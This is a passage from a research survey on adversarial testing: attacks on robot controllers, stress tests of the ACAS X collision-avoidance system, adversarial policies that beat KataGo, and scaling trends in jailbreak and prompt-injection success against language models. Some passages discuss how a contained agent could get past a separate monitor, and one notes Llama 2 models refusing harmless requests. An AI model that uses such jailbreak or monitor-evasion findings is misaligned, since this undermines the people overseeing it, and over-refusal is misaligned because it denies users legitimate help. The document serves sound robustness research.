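| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | **−89** | 51 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | **4,111** |
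| Hopper | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | **1,129** | 1,141 |
| Hopper | Radial | 3,487 | **859** | 888 | 937 |
| Hopper | SA-ATLA | 3,261 | **869** | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | **615** | 772 | 856 |
| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | **596** | 761 | 727 |
| Hopper | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | **1,569** | 1,642 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | **401** | 591 |
| Walker2d | Radial | 3,114 | **543** | 792 | 824 |
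| Walker2d | SA-ATLA | 6,132 | **222** | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | **1,624** | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | **185** | 257 | 284 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | **2,155** | 3,620 |

Reward without an attack was a poor predictor of robustness. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL had the highest reward of the six controllers without an attack, 5,666, but its reward fell to 401 under the Robust Sarsa attack and −89 under the SA-RL attack. On Walker2d, it again had the highest reward without an attack and the lowest under attack.

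Of the three families of attacks, Robust Sarsa, the oldest, did the most damage in ten of the 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, even though more than half of the attackers used PA-AD. Some of the margins are negligible, but for PA-ATLA on Walker2d, Robust Sarsa caused a loss of 72%, while a red team that used only SA-RL would have reported a loss of 19%.

When Sun and colleagues introduced PA-ATLA, they found nearly the opposite order for their own Walker2d controller. It scored 3,966 under Robust Sarsa, 3,450 under SA-RL and only 2,248 under PA-AD. The two teams used different training runs and code, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The strongest attack in one study may not be the strongest in the next, so it would be unsafe to test with that attack alone.

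The best settings within a family also differed between defences. Andam and colleagues compared the 5% of PA-AD settings that did the most damage to each defence and found little overlap. A tester who tunes an attack on one controller and reuses it on another may therefore be running a weak attack without knowing it.

Andam and colleagues also compared five controllers under 432 PA-AD attackers. Both the mean and the median ranked first a controller that collapsed under a few attackers, ahead of one that never collapsed. A controller's worst result is more relevant against a capable attacker, who would try many settings and keep the best. An average over attackers is a sensible forecast if the next attacker is a random draw from the same population. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting either the worst result or the average over the most damaging few per cent of attackers. The percentage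 chosen can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis does better than SA-Reg if the average covers at most the most damaging 2% of attackers, and SA-Reg does better if it covers more.

To check whether a smaller search could have found equally damaging attacks, the team trained Robust Sarsa attackers with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen settings against the PA-ATLA controllers. None did more damage than the best attacker from the full grid of 144 settings, though the larger samples came closer. The full evaluation of six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours for each body, or almost a year on a single processor. That figure excludes the tests used to select the controllers, which are tiny networks with two layers of 64 units each.

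A larger ε also makes an attacker stronger, but the added damage can vary widely between controllers. On Walker2d, doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1 cut the Advis controller's lowest reward under Robust Sarsa from 3,190 to 910. On HalfCheetah, the Radial controller's reward stayed at about 4,030 when ε tripled from 0.05 to 0.15.

The comparison is less conclusive about the defences than about the attacks, because the older defences might have done better with more training. Andam and colleagues trained every controller for 2 million steps, while Zhang and colleagues trained their ATLA controllers for 5 million on these three bodies and gave the best ones a memory. The comparison still shows that a tester who uses too few attackers can badly overestimate a given controller's robustness.

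Few real attackers would spend a year of processor time on one robot. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue for reasons like this against preparing only for the worst case. An attacker must first get past protected sensors, and learning the optimal attack is hard with limited computing power. A controller built for the worst case may also do worse when it is not under attack. The Hopper results fit this, since Advis kept the most reward under attack but had the lowest reward of the six without one. Liu, Deng and colleagues instead propose keeping several policies and switching between them according to the reward each earns in use.

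That is a reasonable way to handle a mixture of mostly weak attackers. It is less reassuring for an operator who expects attackers to improve, because better algorithms can make the optimal attack easier to find. In Pong, a better algorithm removed most of the difficulty with no additional training steps.

### Finding failures without tampering

The warehouse red team does not alter the scanner's readings and stages only scenes that could occur in practice. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied how much a learned search can speed up finding failures under similar limits. One agent drove a simulated car and had to avoid hitting a wall, and the other had to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. The attacker could choose only the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose), and only from the range the agent met in normal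 operation.

The final humanoid agent was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and failed about once in 110,000, which left an attacker hardly any failures to learn from. Earlier, weaker versions of the agent had failed much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used their records to train a network to predict the probability f(x) that an agent fails from starting condition x. They then drew 10,000 random starting poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

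Across five driving agents, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 with random testing to 5 with guided search. Across five humanoid agents, it fell from 110,000 to 33. The median speed-ups were 198-fold for the driving agents and 3,100-fold for the humanoids. In the humanoid case, random testing would have taken about 77 hours, while guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

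M is the factor by which a new attacker may favour certain attacks compared with the red team, and these results indicate how large it can be. Choosing the riskiest of 10,000 random poses can make any pose at most 10,000 times as likely as before, so M is at most 10,000 for the humanoid and, by the same reasoning, 1,000 for the car. The measured speed-ups were 20% to 31% of these limits. A 3,100-fold gain would push the warehouse robot's bound of 0.1% per attempt above 100%, making it useless. The attacker would need only the robot's training records and some computing time.

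More computing time continued to speed up the search, but with diminishing returns. Cutting the number of candidates to a tenth lengthened the median search for a humanoid failure from 33 episodes to 173, while increasing it tenfold made the search only 2.4 times faster.

In these experiments, the failures of weaker agents predicted those of stronger ones. The method assumes that both fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the failure probability splits into two factors, f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g measures how hard the starting condition x is and h measures how fragile the agent θ is. The failures of weak agents then show which conditions are hard, and a stronger agent just fails less often in all of them.

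To check whether the predictor was missing whole types of failure, Uesato and colleagues used it for importance sampling and compared the estimated failure rates with the results of up to 20 million random episodes. The estimates would have varied widely if the predictor had badly underrated some type of failure. But 15,000 guided episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed about 510,000.

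Replaying the exact situations in which earlier versions had failed was less reliable than using the predictor. It usually beat random testing on the humanoid, but one of the five agents passed every old test case and still fell from other poses. A developer who reran only the old cases would have missed those failures. The predictor succeeded because it had learned what the hard poses had in common.

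More training did not always make an agent safer. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from one training run, and the failure rate rose and fell from one version to the next. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

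The weak and strong agents in these experiments had the same network design and the same task, so the results don't show whether a weak agent's failures predict those of a strong agent that has learned a different way of moving. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The search also couldn't have found a new kind of attack, because every starting condition came from the normal range.

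A search can target failures still better if it measures how close each attempt came to one. Müller and colleagues do this for their ships by scoring the margin by which a vessel obeys the collision rules. A vessel that never meets another one obeys the give-way rules trivially, so the algorithm first steers a second vessel into an encounter where a rule applies, then tries to shrink the margin. The team adds the violations found this way to the vessel's training scenarios and reports more consistent compliance. As with ATLA, though, the training relies on one search method, so if that same method later found no violations, this would be weaker evidence than if a different method found none.

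### Attacking the safeguard itself

None of the controllers described so far had a runtime monitor or shield. The nearest equivalent is a test of a safeguard for human pilots. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) attacked prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft system that detects when a collision is likely and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The simulated pilots followed the system's vertical commands after a delay of five seconds, or three for a follow-up command. A search algorithm chose how they flew the rest of the time.

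The algorithm earned a higher reward for sequences that ended with two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and for manoeuvres that were likely under a statistical model of real air traffic. Without the reward for likely manoeuvres, the search would mostly have returned unrealistic flying that no safeguard could correct.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These are not accident rates, since Lee and colleagues started from situations that were already dangerous and judged many of the resulting manoeuvres extremely rare in practice. But several of the failures arose from the safeguard's timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot climbed from below into the other aircraft's path. In some encounters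 between three aircraft, the system coordinated them in pairs and gave all three the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

The simulated pilots were in much the same position as a contained agent, because the search optimised their behaviour while the safeguard tried to override it. But they always obeyed once the delay was over, and a contained agent might be far less cooperative.

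Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X fails to resolve but its predecessor, TCAS, handles safely. They found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting situations, even though they consider ACAS X much safer overall. Tests that an older safeguard passed may therefore not be passed by a better one.

A stronger search did better here too. *Adaptive Stress Testing* used a tree search, which tries out sequences of manoeuvres and extends the promising ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced it with deep reinforcement learning in simulated driving tests and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less effort. Lee and colleagues used a single search budget of 2,000 iterations per encounter in their two-aircraft tests. In the 82 encounters where the search found no near-collision, they could not tell whether one was impossible or the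 search had missed it.

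## Do stronger attackers keep finding new exploits in games?

Games let us ask a more precise question than the aircraft tests did, because game theory defines exactly how much the best possible attacker could gain. The simulated robot that lost to an opponent that never stood up was not especially good at its own task, so more training might have removed its weakness. The best Go programs already play far better than any human, so a lack of skill would not explain a weakness in them.

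### Exploitability

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can profit by switching alone. The exploitability of a strategy is the extra payoff, above the equilibrium value, that an opponent gets by playing the best possible reply to it. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the exploitability of a first player's strategy μ as

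max_ν V₂(μ, ν) − V₂(μ*, ν*),

where V₂ is the second player's expected payoff, ν runs over every strategy that player could use, and (μ*, ν*) is an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the game's value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who has only tried rock averages 0 against the same player, so testing against that opponent alone would make the player look unexploitable.

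The same could be true of any trained attacker. Its payoff can't exceed that of the best reply, so that payoff is only a lower bound on exploitability. Finding the exact figure requires computing the best reply, which nobody can do in a large game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of possible Go positions at about 10¹⁷².

The baseline win rate for an attacker in Go is 50%, because a program wins half its games against a copy of itself. A 97% win rate therefore shows a large weakness, but a 42% win rate does not show that the program is exploitable in the strict sense. An attacker that wins 42% of its games can still reveal an exploit if it is a poor player that wins only by provoking one particular blunder. A safeguard has to meet a higher standard than a Go program does. A speed limit that failed in 42% of attempts would be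 useless.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, and more visits mean more search. Without search, the network is comparable to one of the top 100 European players. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move.

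Wang and colleagues trained their attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required access to the network's outputs for any position but not to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so each attacker started against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to opponents that used more search.

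The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which let the attacker end the game while ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a safeguard, a hard-coded rule that prevents KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The rule hardly affected KataGo's playing strength, and the next attacker won none of its games by getting KataGo to pass early.

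That next attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different kind of exploit, the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then eventually captures the whole ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger in time, although any amateur could save the ring by capturing the small group first. Using only 600 visits, the attacker won 97% of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits.

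The attacker beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo. Being good at a task is therefore different from being good at breaking a system that performs it, and a red team of Go champions might never have found this exploit. But weaker attackers may be able to use an exploit that only a stronger one could find. After the automated search found this one, human experts learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

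### KataGo trains on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other configurations. This training worked well against the known attacker. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

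Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the May 2023 version, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions and two defences of their own. The table lists the main results. The last column shows the attacker's total training compute, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, divided by the defended system's.

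| Defended system | Attacker | Visits by defended system | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
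| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
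| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The "gift" attack against the December 2023 version was new. Tseng and colleagues started this attacker from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so that it would explore. It learned to set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids. The attack was less effective when KataGo searched more, but 512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play.

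In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training data. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the May 2023 attacker against the newest KataGo. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. By their figures, the retraining took about 290 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. Someone who keeps an old attacker can thus update it with relatively little compute.

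At 4,096 visits, the cyclic attackers won 97%, 47%, 65% and 75% of their games against the four successive versions of KataGo. Each version faced a different attacker, so the drop and later rise are weak evidence that the defence worked at first and then wore off. Each figure is only a lower bound on how often an attacker could beat that version, and the 47% may reflect a mediocre attacker more than a robust KataGo.

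### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on one attack stopped that attack, so Tseng and colleagues tried to work through the possible attacks in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat its latest opponent in more than 95% of games at 256 search visits per move, though it rarely reached 100%. After nine rounds, it beat all the attackers it had trained against.

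The defended system still lost to the next attacker in the series, which trained for longer than its predecessors and won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This attacker took 7,337 GPU-days to train, about a third of the roughly 21,700 that went into KataGo's original training but more than the roughly 6,600 that the defence added. Most of the defence's compute went into training the attackers it learned from, and the final attacker's total includes those same predecessors. The attack used 26% as much compute as the defended system's total of 28,296 GPU-days, but that figure may understate the attack's compute relative to the defence's, because most of the total was KataGo's original training.

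The defended systems from rounds five, six and eight held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat every system in the series, even when the systems searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three systems were no more robust than the last one and that their own attackers had got stuck during training. A developer who had stopped after round eight would have released a system with an encouraging test result but the same weakness as before. Extrapolating from weak attackers is difficult in general because, when an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the system is robust or the attacker's search got stuck.

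Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate systems. It started from the same early checkpoint as the gift attacker and used less than 5% of the defended system's compute. It won 81% of its games when the defended system searched with 512 visits, but at 4,096 visits it won 4% and had stopped improving. A second new attacker, which started from the original cyclic attacker, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when the defended system searched much more.

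The fresh attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so a red team that used it alone would have judged the system nearly secure. The final attacker of the series, with about five times as much compute, won 59% at the same setting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the final attacker had also adapted to each of the earlier defended systems in turn. But it does show that a low success rate for one competent attacker doesn't rule out a much higher rate for another.

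The defence also made the system weaker in ordinary games. After nine rounds, it lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of playing strength to make the system more robust.

### A different kind of network

Several other strong Go programs have the same weakness. Like KataGo, they use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals and plays at about the level of the best humans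 at 32,768 visits.

The non-convolutional program lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits to a cyclic attacker retrained against it. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never played a program of this type. The convolutional design is therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

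This defended system was much smaller than KataGo, with 563 GPU-days of training. The attacker used nearly five times as much, 2,632 GPU-days in total. Most of that went into training the original cyclic attacker, and the retraining added about 410 GPU-days. The result shows that the weakness carries over to another design, but it is poor evidence that an attacker could be trained from scratch against such a program with little compute.

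KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026, according to the project's site, which describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The site lists no tests against trained attackers, and nobody appears to have published a new attack on these networks. There is some reason to expect them to defend better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that mixes transformer blocks with the usual convolutional ones and defends better against the cyclic attacker than a purely convolutional network does. However, the mixed network faced an existing attacker, and every defence so far has handled existing attackers well.

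### How many exploits are left?

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defended system to beat them. They think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find those attacks.

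The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. The fresh attacker needed slightly more than four times as much compute to cope with four times as many visits, largely because the training games became slower. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo even when it searched much more deeply. The added compute could help an operator considerably if its attackers have limited resources, even if the defended system remains beatable in principle.

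Most of the later exploits were variations on the cyclic attack. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, but the underlying mistake was the same. Most of the attackers started from the original cyclic attacker, which made variations on its attack more likely. Of the two that started from the earlier checkpoint, one rediscovered the cyclic attack and the other found the gift attack. This overlap is also encouraging, since a real fix might remove most of the danger if strong attackers keep finding the same weakness, but two training runs are far too few to estimate how many kinds of exploit remain.

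It can also be very hard to defend against every variant of a single kind of attack. Novices can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, and the differences between its variants hardly matter to a human player. KataGo trained on cyclic positions for well over a year, and the system in the nine rounds faced a new version each time. Both learned to handle the versions they had seen but then lost to slightly different ones. So blocking a known exploit didn't ensure protection against close variants, let alone against a new kind of attack.

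Unlike the other defenses, the ban on passing closed its loophole, because a simple rule could describe every case of the mistake. Nobody has written a similar rule for when a ring of stones is in danger. KataGo was trained on examples instead, and it learned something narrower than the intended idea.

More computation during play helped the defender, but unevenly. Sixteen times as many visits cut the retrained attacker's win rate from 65% to 27% against the December 2023 version, but only from 75% to 56% against the May 2024 version. Eight times as many visits nearly eliminated the fresh attacker's wins. So a system that checks its decisions for longer may pass a test against one attacker and remain vulnerable to another that makes the same kind of attack.

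### Poker, StarCraft and fighting games

Other researchers had built attackers to measure exploitability before the work on KataGo. For some variants of poker, they used a search called local best response to find lower bounds on exploitability. Wang and colleagues note that this search depends on rules of thumb specific to poker, so it can't be applied to Go. At about the same time as the KataGo attack, Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the best reply to a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo adapted. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at least as well as one of the top 200 professionals.

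A trained attacker tends to settle on the first exploit that works. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which needs no training and searches for game situations in which a program performs badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. Tseng and colleagues found this kind of variety lacking.

AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained against attackers. Ding describes a league of three types of agent. The main agents practise against themselves and earlier members of the league. The main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and the league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole league so far. The main agents then learn to deal with the weaknesses the exploiters find.

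In work first published in 2024, Ding, Li and others tested league training and four alternatives on the fighting game Street Fighter. Both players controlled the same character, and separate agents learned to play on the left and right of the screen. Independent learning trains two agents against each other's latest version. Two-timescale learning does the same, but one agent learns more slowly. Fictitious self-play trains against a random choice of earlier opponents, while PSRO chooses the mixture of earlier opponents by solving for an equilibrium among them. The team then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving.

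The table gives the results for the left and right agents, with ratings in Elo, as in chess. The starting agent had trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

| Training method | Best rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
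| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The left-hand agent from league training was rated 600 points higher than the left-hand agent from independent learning, a gap that normally corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Yet a new exploiter beat the league agent 94% of the time and the independent agent 96% of the time. League training made the agent much better against ordinary opponents but barely helped against one trained specifically to beat it.

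The league also shows how a built-in red team can make an agent seem more robust than it is. At one point in training, the current main agent on one side was beating every agent on the other side, including the exploiters, except its own counterpart. It then lost to the next attacker. Similarly, the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of training against attackers had beaten all of them, but it lost to the next one.

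These agents were much weaker than KataGo, though. The game's built-in opponent defeated most of those in the final comparison, and human testers could beat them fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment. A trained exploiter's success against them is therefore not surprising.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a similar test with stronger players in competitive Pokémon battles. An exploiter first trained to imitate recorded play won about 100% of its games against each of four top-rated agents after 3 million training steps. One of the agents trained for this benchmark had won games against a human expert who had qualified for the world championships. The human players noticed weak moments in its play, and strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. An attacker can apparently learn to exploit a fixed opponent without a long training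 run.

### An upper bound on exploitability

In small games, some learning methods can limit how much any attacker could gain, including attackers that nobody has trained. They do this by tracking regret, which is how much better a player would have done with the best single strategy in hindsight.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff when the players use strategies x and y. Suppose two learners play each other for many rounds, with an average payoff of A to the first player, and let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies. Their regrets per round are

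R₁ = max_x u(x, ȳ) − A and R₂ = A − min_y u(x̄, y).

Adding them cancels A and gives

max_x u(x, ȳ) − min_y u(x̄, y) = R₁ + R₂.

The left side is the total that the best possible opponents could gain, compared with the equilibrium, against the two average strategies. If both regrets are small, no opponent can gain much. The maximum and minimum cover every strategy in the game, so the result doesn't depend on how good the available attackers are.

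Counterfactual regret minimization reduces regret at each decision in a game with hidden cards. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) applies it to Kuhn poker, a three-card game with six possible deals. Each seat has only 64 complete plans, so a computer can check them all and find the best reply exactly. Exploitability here is the gain available to an opponent, averaged over the two seats. Choosing at random at every decision has an exploitability of 11/24, or about 0.46 chips per hand, and an equilibrium strategy has zero. The learned strategies averaged 0.016 after 256 updates and 0.0036 after 4,096. The standard theoretical bound shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, which would be fourfold here, and the measured value fell about 4.5-fold.

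An attacker with a thousand times more computing power would gain no more against these strategies, because the calculation already accounts for the attacker's best plan. The warehouse operator could not get this kind of upper bound from 3,000 unsuccessful attempts.

An equilibrium is much harder to reach in larger games. Programs based on counterfactual regret minimization have beaten professional poker players, and DeepNash approximated an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. Tseng and colleagues suggest that DeepNash's approach or PSRO might find and remove weaknesses like the cyclic attack automatically. But nobody can check every possible reply in games this large, so researchers must again rely on trained attackers to measure how close a program has come to equilibrium. Training toward an equilibrium may also still leave large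 weaknesses, since PSRO does this and its Street Fighter agents lost 88% to 97% of their games to a new exploiter.

Even an exact bound covers only the moves that the rules of the game allow. In Kuhn poker, the rules list every possible move. To get a similar bound for the warehouse, someone would have to list everything that could happen with the people, the parcels and the robot, including a tall parcel standing in front of the scanner.

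## How does attacker strength change the success rate against language-model safeguards?

Nobody can list every sentence that a person might type to a language model, so nobody can compute an exact bound like the one for Kuhn poker. But language models provide the largest body of measurements in which researchers deliberately varied the attacker's strength. Most of these measurements concern jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else, so that the model ends up working for the attacker.

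### Weak and strong models as attackers

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to get its target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests. The team ran four published attack methods and kept the best result for each pair. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so that a refusal to take part would not look like a lack of skill. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

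Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any single target, the success rate followed an S-curve in the gap between the two models' capabilities. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, the gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)],

and the fitted curve is

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 95% to 99% counts as a much bigger step than going from 50% to 54%. The constant b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable, and k sets how fast it changes with the gap. The median curve across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker as capable as its target therefore succeeds on 31% of requests, and each extra unit of δ multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. For a target that scores 85%, the median curve gives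 these rates:

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 62% | 5% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 85% | 31% |
| 95% | 79% |

The strongest attacker that Panfilov and colleagues tested scored about 62%. The last three rows extend the curve beyond that score, and this extrapolation may not be valid.

A red team that is much weaker than its target will find little, whether or not exploits exist. If the 50 requests were independent, an attacker with a score of 35% would have a 68% chance of finding nothing. An attacker that matched the target would succeed on about 16 of the same 50 requests, against the same target with the same safety training. As in Kaur's formula for campaigns, a clean result from a much weaker red team is therefore weak evidence that no exploits exist.

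Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how human testers will do against future models. They assigned the human a fixed score of 89.8%. On the median curve, that person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model, 11% against a model scoring 95% and under 1% against one scoring 99%. A developer who kept the same human red team from one model to the next would therefore see its success rate fall, because the newer model would be harder for those testers to break. The same improvement should not be expected against attackers who also use newer models, because the capability gap, δ, does not change if both sides improve equally.

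There is some evidence that the curve generalizes beyond the data used to fit it. A version fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted the success rates against the most capable commercial reasoning models, which were not in the fit. All of those models were stronger than every attacker, so the check covers only attackers weaker than their targets. Even in that range, the median curve is a poor guide to very small rates. For the widest gaps, with δ below −3.5, Panfilov and colleagues report that success never exceeded 20%, while the median curve predicts about 0.1%.

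Four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, resisted attackers far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models refuse too much in general, including some harmless requests, and that the Llama 3 model had been trained on attacks. Later Llama models followed the same trend as the other targets. So a developer can make a model much harder to break than its capability suggests, but most developers had not done so.

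The formula's measure of the attacker is also only a proxy. Stronger attack methods shifted the whole curve in the attacker's favour, even with the same attacking model. Attack success tracked exam results in social sciences such as psychology more closely than results in science and mathematics. This might mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, although almost all of the scores rise together. A better judge of the attacker's drafts helped only when the attacker had to pick one attempt, and made no difference when all 25 counted.

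*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, tested eight attackers against two Llama 3.1 models and found that the smallest, Phi-3.5-mini, did best, with success rates of 10.3% and 13.0%. Llama-3.1-70B, which is many times larger, reached only 4.2% and 2.9%. These attacks tested for unfaithful answers, not harmful ones, so the results don't refute the trend for jailbreaks, but they are a reason not to rank red teams by the size of the model they use. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that special training could turn a weak model into a strong attacker, which an exam score would not show.

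Capability helped the defence in these experiments because the target model was its own safeguard, and a more capable model is better at noticing what a request is for. If the contained agent is instead trying to get past a separate monitor, its capability helps the attack, and the same kind of curve would predict that a more capable agent gets past a fixed monitor more often.

### Computing power on both sides

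Computing power, unlike an exam score, has a price, and researchers can measure it in the same units for the attacker and the defender. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) measures both for models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers that, for example, separate spam from ordinary email. Success is unambiguous with a classifier, because an attack works if the model sorted the text correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

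The defence was adversarial training. In each round, the team attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. At every stage, however, the success rate rose smoothly as attackers used more computing power, with no point at which using more stopped helping.

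Howe and colleagues then asked how much computing power A an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2% after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On the spam task, the relation was roughly

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1 for every model size.

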